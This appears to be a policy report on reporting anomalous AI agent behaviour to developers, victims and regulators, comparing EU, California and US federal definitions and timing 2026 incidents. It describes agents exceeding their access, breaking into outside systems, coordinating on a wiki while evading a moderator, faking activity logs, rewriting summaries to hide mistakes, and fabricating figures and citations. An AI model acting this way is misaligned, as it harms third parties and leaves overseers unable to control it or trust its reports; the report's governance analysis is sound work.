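# Fast and trustworthy reporting of anomalous AI behaviour to developers and regulators

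## Background: who reports what, and to whom

An anomaly is behaviour of an AI system that departs from what its operator instructed or expected, whether or not harm follows. Reporting an anomaly means telling the people who can do something about it, with enough evidence that they can check the account. The subject became pressing in 2026. Between July and October of that year OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI systems took unauthorised actions during training or testing, by the count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

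In one of those cases, late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions forbade actions such as logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

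### Agents and the people around them

The model in Philadelphia was working as an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber defence (CISA), defines agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on their own in pursuit of a goal. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI.) An agent usually consists of a generative model plus scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line. In some agents, further software directs several sub-agents. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, an agent's mistake can affect someone else's system without a person acting on it first.

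The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model, such as a bank that runs a customer service agent on it. The operator is whoever sets the agent's task and limits in a given run, and may be either the developer or a deployer. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was both developer and operator.

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, sometimes with the usual safeguards reduced, so they may be the first to see a model misbehave. For example, in August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of a US member of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

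An affected party is a person or organisation outside the developer whose systems, data or interests the behaviour affected. It need not use AI. A regulator is a public body with legal power over the developer or the deployer. Other authorities without that power, such as security agencies, may want the same reports.

Resellers, cloud companies and other vendors often stand between the developer and the final user, and it is not always clear which of them has to tell whom. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants in a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the standards agency, saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

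Long-standing cybersecurity reporting rules are mostly written for victims who discover an attack and report it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes attacks in which the AI is the object from cases in which the AI is the subject, meaning that its use or malfunction causes the harm. In the second case, the organisation best placed to know what happened is often the one whose system caused the harm, and the affected organisation may not know that anything happened. This is a large part of why people ask whether such reports can be trusted.

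### Logs, transcripts and monitors

A log is a running record of events on a computer system, such as logins, requests and changed files. A transcript is the record of one agent run, with the inputs, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls (commands to other software) and its outputs. A monitor is an automated system, often an AI model, that reads another system's activity and raises alerts.

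The developer or another vendor usually holds the transcript, while the affected party holds the logs of the system that the agent reached. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises potential victims to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the receiving system's own log. This advice suits Mitiga's business but is sound, although the receiving system's log can't show why the agent acted. Police records could show that a form arrived at 11:27 p.m., but Anthropic needed the transcript to judge that the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic said further analysis might change that judgment, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

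### The path of a report

An event can be reported only after a person or an automated system detects it. The first sign may be an alert from a monitor, an odd entry in a log, or something found in a search through old transcripts weeks later. In Philadelphia, detection took 72 days.

Next, the person who sees the alert escalates it internally to someone with the authority to stop the run and contact outsiders. This is easy to get wrong under pressure, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set their indicators and severity scores beforehand and to rehearse. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it was still "improving and iterating on AI safety incident-specific protocols".

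Sometimes an outsider notices anomalous behaviour first and has to report it to the developer. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a notice about an intruder in its systems that appeared to be an autonomous agent. Hugging Face did not know which model was driving the agent. *The Courtesy Regime*, by harmoniousdiscourse, recounts that OpenAI identified the agent as its own five days later. A victim in that position has evidence but nobody to send it to. The three agencies ask developers to open channels for reports from outsiders, but a channel helps only once the victim has some idea whose agent it was.

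The developer notifies affected parties and the government. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise treating parties as affected even if an agent only passed through their systems on its way to the final target. Developers should share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' response teams. They make legally required reports to the government first, then voluntary ones to NIST and the NSA.

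The last step is a public account. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the agencies as wanting this "as early as feasible", where appropriate. Anthropic's October disclosure went through all of these steps. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the company notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and published a report that left out the names of outside organisations because some of them had requested this.

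The order in which parties are told can vary. An affected party with an unfixed vulnerability in its systems needs to know before the public does, and a developer may have to warn it long before anyone has finished investigating.

### What each recipient can do

Only the party running the agent can stop it directly. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that after finding the false tip, Anthropic shut down the automated process that had produced it. Anthropic later cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A developer can also search its other transcripts for the same behaviour, which outsiders can't do unless the developer shares them. If the agent belongs to a deployer, the deployer can switch it off and revoke its passwords and permissions.

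The affected party can fix the flaw that a model exploited. In another of the cases Anthropic disclosed, its model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on a university's server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic could stop its model from doing that again, but others could still exploit the flaw until the university repaired the script. An affected party can also look for damage that the developer cannot see. After being told, Philadelphia police found the original submission in the website's records and confirmed that the email was still in the spam folder, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*.

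Authorities can warn others, in confidence if necessary. This matters because models from different developers may share a vulnerability, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They call for ways to send a finding to everyone who has to act on it. A government body that receives reports from several companies can also notice when two of them describe the same failure.

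Some authorities can also compel answers. The Office of Rep. Casar lacks that power. In a second letter to Anthropic, it asked whether anyone there or at Irregular, its evaluation partner, had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office repeated the question because Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed it. A company takes little legal risk by answering a letter incompletely, but it risks more if it does the same with a subpoena.

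The public has the fewest powers and the least information. Researchers outside the companies depend heavily on public incident databases, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these contain only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, take their material from news articles. Independent researchers will probably never study an anomaly that nobody publishes.

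### Fast reports and well-evidenced reports

People want these reports to be fast, and they want to be able to trust them. The two demands pull against each other.

A fast report can be wrong or badly incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. By September a search of 481 million transcripts had brought the number to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also warns that responders who cannot see what an AI system is doing may misjudge how far a problem extends and suspend far more than they need to.

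A careful report can arrive too late to be useful. For example, a month-long investigation won't help an organisation whose systems an agent is exploring today. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

The conflict between speed and trustworthiness is milder than it looks in one respect, because saving transcripts and logs in the first hour helps the slow report as much as the fast one. AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce an incident afterwards, a difficulty the same workshop discussed. Evidence that isn't saved at the time may be lost. Working out what the evidence means takes longer, but a developer can send a short first notice before that work is finished.

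### Three purposes

How fast a report must be and how much proof it needs depend on what the recipient will use it for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats as unresolved what purposes incident reports should serve and what information each purpose requires. The three main purposes are stopping ongoing harm, holding someone responsible, and learning from incidents.

They correspond roughly to three activities set out in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Incident response happens in real time, between internal teams and affected parties, and aims to contain the incident. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority within a set period after the event. Information sharing is continuous and runs in all directions among companies, researchers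 and governments. In a brief published the same week, the Forum (2026) warned that treating these activities as one produces mechanisms that do none of them well.

A report meant to stop harm must arrive within minutes or hours, and reasonable suspicion is enough to send one. The recipient needs to know which system is involved, what it seems to be doing and how to cut it off. A false alarm usually only interrupts a test, which is much less harmful than leaving an agent running inside someone else's network. False alarms do more harm when people depend on the agent's work, and the Japanese warning about needless shutdowns applies to those cases.

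Assigning responsibility can wait for weeks or months, but it requires much better proof. A regulator or a court has to establish who knew what, and when, against a company that may dispute every point. It needs original records and some assurance that nobody has altered them. An early notice still helps, because an authority that knows about an event can ask the company to preserve its records. The Forum advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members have an interest in this because they would have to meet the deadlines, but the advice is reasonable when the purpose is to assign responsibility. It would be dangerous to apply it to warnings about harm still in progress.

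Learning is the slowest of the three, and individual reports can have gaps as long as there are many of them and they are comparable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists surfacing novel risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurers among the uses of incident information. All of these improve with more reports, including reports of near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels suit such early signals better than formal reporting does. But more reports achieve little unless somebody analyses them, and Bommasani and colleagues caution that overly broad criteria have made the useful reports hard to find in other fields.

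Learning from incidents also depends on candour, which holding people responsible can discourage. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a frank account of what failed and what the engineers knew is valuable for preventing the next incident and equally valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Aviation partly addresses this by having NASA, the US space agency, collect some reports confidentially on behalf of the aviation regulator, so that a pilot can describe a mistake without reporting it to the regulator under their own name. Confidential reporting is less suited to investigating a particular company, since the regulator then needs the names.

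The Philadelphia report served the three purposes unequally. It came too late to stop anything, because a spam filter had already kept the tip from investigators. The dates matter most for determining responsibility, and the crucial one, 28 September, is the date Anthropic gave the police for its own discovery. Other developers could learn most from a small detail in Anthropic's public account, that the model's list of prohibited actions did not include submitting a form.

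## Which anomalies should be reported

The EU, California and the US federal agencies define reportable events very differently, so whether anyone had to report the Philadelphia tip depends on which definition applies. The tip hurt nobody, and Anthropic had not told its model to avoid web forms.

Malfunctions, anomalies, security flaws, near misses and incidents need to be distinguished first. An agent malfunctions when it fails at its job, for example by misreading a table and returning the wrong figure for a company's earnings. An anomaly can happen without a malfunction, because an agent may complete its task perfectly in a way nobody wanted. An API key (a password that one program uses to get into another) left on a public webpage is a security flaw, whether or not anyone ever uses it. If an agent finds the key and tries it without permission, that is an anomaly. The event is a near miss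 if the key has expired and an incident if it works.

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California adopted one later that year.

### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* sets out the definition. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

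- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Almost any failure can qualify, but only if it has already led, directly or indirectly, to a grave outcome. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance on a parallel duty for AI systems lists examples of such failures, including misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

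Legislators wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products set up for some use, and then relied on it for the underlying models without adapting it. "Property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, so an agent that breaks into a computer and steals data may not count as seriously harming property. The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, has similar wording, but neither document binds companies or courts.

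A break-in by a model still fits the wording awkwardly, since a breach "related to the model" sounds like an attack on the model. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Commission's examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment, so the model itself can cause the breach. The prefix "self-" is weak evidence for this reading. The Code offers better support, because signatories must report a serious breach if their model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly.

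The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development, except testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers were unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test that was meant to be contained.

### California's critical safety incident

California's *SB 53* requires frontier developers to report four categories of critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI notes in its proposed amendments to the law that two of these, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause "death or bodily injury". A third category covers catastrophic harm that has already occurred, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

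Deception by a model is the only category that requires no injury or damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break it into conditions that a case must meet all at once:

- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".
- It does so "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
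- The manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer has to judge the last condition for itself, often before it understands what happened. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of knowledge, so a law shouldn't demand it in advance. Their objection seems right, and this demand is probably the worst defect in the definition.

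The bill's definition is deliberately limited. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

### The federal control incident

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 starts from a different place. A control incident, as National Law Review sets it out, has these elements:

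- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Nobody instructed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator imposed that limit to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

The list does not include harm. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions. According to SecurityWeek, CISA had used a definition in an earlier exercise with industry that treated the AI system mainly as the thing at risk.

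An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Attackers can direct an agent by building a backdoor into the model or by prompt injection, which means planting text in a webpage or file so that an agent reading it takes it for a command. The agencies treat actions produced in either way as instructed, because they want to know whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

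This test is sensible for learning about models, since an agent that follows an attacker's instructions has a different problem from one that causes the same harm unprompted. It is less useful for deciding whether to report, because the victim's loss is the same in both cases and nobody may know on the first day whether planted text was involved. The guidance is voluntary in any case.

### Hard cases

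California officials have ruled publicly only on the Hugging Face case, so most entries below simply apply the wording to the facts.

| Case | EU: serious incident? | California: critical safety incident? | US guidance: control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes on the Commission's reading; doubtful on the Act's own wording | No, according to state officials | Yes |
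| OpenAI agents post on a dormant German wiki, spring 2026 | Doubtful, though OpenAI did file a report | Probably not | Very likely |
| A model files a practice form on a live police site | Probably not | No | Arguable: an implicit limit, and at least a near miss |
| A prompt injection misleads an agent | Only if serious harm or a serious breach follows | Only if injury or catastrophic damage follows | No, because the action counts as instructed |
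| A model deceives its developer, but only in testing | Not without serious harm | No if the test was designed to elicit deception; otherwise only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes if it was uninstructed and significantly compromised a control |

The federal definition catches the most and compels nothing. The two binding ones largely wait for harm.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but in this case an AI company's own agents carried out the intrusion.

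The officials' reading is defensible. No one was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting. When Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions for deception in July, they thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Outside investigators have since strengthened that part of the case by finding that some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. And OpenAI designed the evaluation to test the agents' hacking skills, not to elicit deception. The obstacle is the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk, which a lawyer could argue either way.

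In Europe, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI regards this as partly luck. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and the duty to report might not have applied if only that model had been involved. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the episode was under way. OpenAI did not report another case, from May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

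### The wiki episode

DSEWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. In the spring of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed web research tasks turned it into a message board. OpenAI had apparently set up the agents' web access so that they could read most sites but post to very few. The wiki's software was so old that it accepted edits through the kind of request a browser uses to view a page, and the agents used such requests to post.

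According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents began posting on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

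The agents mostly swapped answers. They also tried to predict upcoming questions, shared ways around their web access restrictions, and kept "heartbeat" pages to work out when their sessions were about to end, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They used more than 3,700 account names, including "OpenAIResearcher". Human-like browsing from OpenAI's San Francisco network first appeared on 21 June, the day before the posts stopped. The researchers who reconstructed the episode took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found the activity and shut it down.

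OpenAI told the public nothing. On 4 September those researchers, an independent group called the Nightingale Collective, published their reconstruction of events from the wiki's edit history. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also disputed that the activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. Fortune (2026) reported that within days the collective had found several more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had done similar things.

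OpenAI explained that it had put the two cases in different categories. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote, referring to behaviour that departs from what people intended. It published findings about misalignment in research papers and in the documents that accompany new models. The Hugging Face intrusion had damaged the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it through its security team's incident process. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described.

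OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replied that OpenAI had signed one, the EU Code of Practice, but conceded that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press had seen a related gap in the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, which assumes a single agent failing once. Thousands of small edits by many agents are hard to describe that way.

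The Commission received a report about the wiki but would not say when, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). If OpenAI filed it in June, the company treated the episode as serious when reporting to the Commission but as routine research elsewhere. If it filed in September, the press may have prompted the report.

The distinction between research and security was a poor guide to who needed to know, although it is a real distinction. Nolan notes that the agents in the Hugging Face case also used an improvised message board to coordinate their cheating. A warning in June could have helped other developers and people who run old wikis, even though nobody had been hurt.

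### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. The framework defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish.

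Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks: cases ready for disclosure, cases needing a minor investigation, and larger investigations, which may involve notifying third parties. OpenAI set target times for only the first two. A published report includes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

The first six reports, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, were these:

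- An unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to carry on with long tasks, inserting instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from users.
- A model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys and used them without authorisation. When that failed, it made the figures up.
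- A model had worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes, and the user wanted a source. It uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- A group of agents that had instructions to use only local files shared them through a public file-hosting site.

Hardly any of this would have to be reported to a regulator under the binding definitions. The summary edits come closest to California's deception category, but they would count only if OpenAI concluded that they materially increased catastrophic risk. The use of the API keys and the public file sharing look like control incidents under the federal guidance, if they were significant enough.

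OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, list every case, or represent the worst ones, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The earliest case dated from October 2025 and was published almost a year later.

The framework's main weakness is that it relies on the company's own judgement about what to publish. OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the absence of a report means that nothing happened or that staff decided not to publish.

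### Moves to widen the legal definitions

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law, including how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, call for expanded incident reporting but are not yet law. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would classify an event as a critical safety incident if it met any one of four triggers, three of which require no harm.

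The Institute for Law & AI has drafted wording for California that would require a developer to report any case in which someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, or critical infrastructure is damaged, whether or not further harm follows. The institute chose these events because a developer can recognise them without first estimating catastrophic risk. It would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. The current law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the main model in the Hugging Face case was trained with that much computation.

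This wording would have covered the Hugging Face and wiki cases, but probably not the Philadelphia form, because the model did not bypass any controls to submit it.

### The argument for reporting near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. With some help from Arnold and Llerena, the argument goes roughly like this:

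1. Reporting exists to show authorities how AI systems fail, preferably before a failure kills someone.
2. Whether a failure does harm often depends on luck, so harmless failures can carry the same lesson as harmful ones.
3. Many of the most informative failures happen in training, evaluation and internal use.
4. Developers do not reliably disclose such failures unless they have to.
5. A duty that covers only harm, or only released models, will therefore miss much of what it exists to find.

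Arnold and Llerena point out that a law that requires reports only after deaths or massive damage gives a government little information it wouldn't get anyway.

Near misses deserve the most attention when the last barrier was outside the developer's control or held by accident. For example, a spam filter that Anthropic did not control stopped the Philadelphia tip, and the same behaviour might have succeeded on another website. If the developer's own safeguard blocks an agent's action as intended, the event is weaker evidence of danger.

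The events of 2026 support the third premise, since the Hugging Face, wiki and Philadelphia cases all involved models under test or in internal use. Arnold and Llerena add that developers tend to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so the gap between what companies and governments know may grow.

On the fourth, the record is mixed but mostly supports GovAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed embarrassing cases unprompted. But OpenAI also kept quiet about the wiki and acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after others had made it public. Two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases like Hugging Face, and one of them says it refused to answer. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. Existing reporting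 duties contributed little to that.

So the conclusion looks sound as far as it goes. The difficulties lie in what a near-miss duty would mean in practice.

A reporting system could be flooded with trivial reports. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". The federal guidance tells organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". If every such attempt is a near miss, a large developer could generate thousands of reports a week, and the handful that matter would be lost among them. The total depends largely on what counts as one report. The wiki could be one report or 17,000, and one is clearly more useful. Grouping events by type eliminates most of the excess reports, although somebody still has to notice when a familiar type turns into something new.

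Vague terms such as "significant", "reasonably foreseeable" and "deceptive" are a harder problem, because a company can persuade itself that they don't require a report, while a nervous one may report everything. Relying on observable events, as the Institute for Law & AI suggests, helps with incidents but is difficult for near misses, where the decisive event did not occur. For these, the institute would instead have developers report whatever they believe bears materially on public safety. It argues that this creates no legal uncertainty because a company knows its own opinion, but a company can also deliberately avoid forming one. To address such wilful blindness, the institute proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A near-miss rule would be much weaker without that duty.

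Cost to small firms is the least persuasive objection to the current laws, because those laws apply to developers of very large models. The objection would be stronger if the duties extended to smaller firms. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, and a start-up with ten employees cannot dedicate staff to incident reporting. A duty to report near misses could apply only to frontier developers. For them, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports of most events, aggregated and anonymised where possible, and a brief notice followed by details when speed matters. They also warn against tying the duty to risk assessments that have no minimum standard, since a company could then report less by assessing its risks less carefully.

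### Severity tiers

The usual reply to all three objections is to sort events by severity and require less information about the minor ones. One workable version has three tiers. In the top tier, the developer files a full individual report when an agent causes serious harm or gets into an outsider's system without permission. In the middle tier, the developer files a short notice when an agent gets past one of its developer's controls without doing either. In the bottom tier, the developer periodically reports counts, by type, of failed attempts and of deception in tests designed to provoke it.

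The Hugging Face case belongs in the top tier. The wiki case belongs at least in the middle tier because the agents evaded limits on posting, even if nobody shows harm. A tier system based on harm alone would have put it at the bottom. The tier for a successful prompt injection depends on its consequences, which avoids arguments about who instructed whom. The 27 edited summaries go into one notice that gives their number.

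The tiers do not cover the Philadelphia form, because the model did not evade a control or break into anything. The middle tier should also include any unapproved action that reaches an outside person or organisation. This would bring in some trivial events, such as a test message to a company's contact form, but a short notice takes little effort.

OpenAI's three tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need. The company has said that the Hugging Face case would have gone into the track for complex investigations involving third parties, the only one without a target date. The public could therefore learn about a simple case of a faked citation sooner than about a break-in. That may be reasonable for a full account, but it would be a bad rule for a first notice to a regulator.

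The right tier for an event may also depend on facts that people don't have at first. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board that later figured in the Hugging Face attack, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI says nobody yet understood the broader implications, so an employee could honestly have put the case in the lowest tier. Developers should therefore have to move a case up when new facts warrant it, and to review minor events again when the same type recurs. By the end of June, OpenAI had apparently found agents using improvised message boards in two separate places, and a quarterly count would have grouped them together.

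## How long reports took in the incidents of 2026

The time between an anomaly and the first report about it has three parts:

- **Detection delay** runs from the event to the first alert or observation of it.
- **Recognition delay** runs from that first sign to the moment when someone with authority understands what it means.
- **Notification delay** runs from recognition to the first report to a given recipient. One incident can have several, because the developer may tell the affected party, the government and the public on different days.

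The delay in reporting an incident includes the time a developer takes to discover it and the time it then takes to notify those affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, and OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency that runs it. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. OpenAI had known about its incident for about 29 days when it gave notice, while Anthropic had known for nine. Better monitoring would have shortened both delays, and OpenAI could also have cut weeks from its own by writing to the agency sooner.

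The figure depends on the starting point too, and the Hugging Face case shows how much.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates, and the times of the main events in UTC. OpenAI's agents were working in test environments that restricted their internet access. They could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

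Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents kept up so much traffic that the server failed late on 4 July. The failure set off another alert on 5 July, and this time responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online that night. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

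They got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected.

Just after noon on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert about odd activity inside its research systems. Nothing yet connected the activity with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of its break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the public on 21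 July.

So the same notice, on 20 July, came after any of these intervals:

| Counting from | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June: alert, after which the evaluation continues | 23 |
| 5 July: alert, after which OpenAI rebuilds the server | 15 |
| 11 July: agents first get into Hugging Face's systems | 9 |
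| 16 July: Hugging Face publishes its notice | 4 |
| 19 July: the alert that leads to the discovery | 1 |

All six figures are correct. The five days cited in some accounts run from Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI's public announcement, though Hugging Face itself heard a day before that announcement. Reporting looks slowest in the first row and fastest in the last, so a company and its critics have reason to cite different figures.

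26 May is the most informative starting point for judging OpenAI's handling, because by then staff had seen something they could have escalated. The team detected the forbidden internet access at about the time it began. Recognition took 55 days, and notification took less than a day. Measuring from the June alert instead changes the recognition delay but not the notification time.

The first 46 of the 55 days count as recognition delay, even though the break-in at Hugging Face hadn't happened yet and nobody could have recognised it. During that period, OpenAI failed to recognise that its agents were repeatedly getting past their limits and helping each other to do it, and this was the fact that called for action.

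Hugging Face also had some reason to want a notice in May. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work wrote to the company's platform using six users' credentials that were already exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, but the users would have wanted to know that their credentials were public and in use.

OpenAI could evidently send a notice quickly. It found the takeover of its package server on 5 July and told JFrog, the company that makes the server software, about the flaw on 6 July. A software flaw is a familiar kind of problem, and it was obvious whom to tell. Knowledge of an unfamiliar problem, agents leaving each other notes, spread poorly inside the company. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 and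 6 July.

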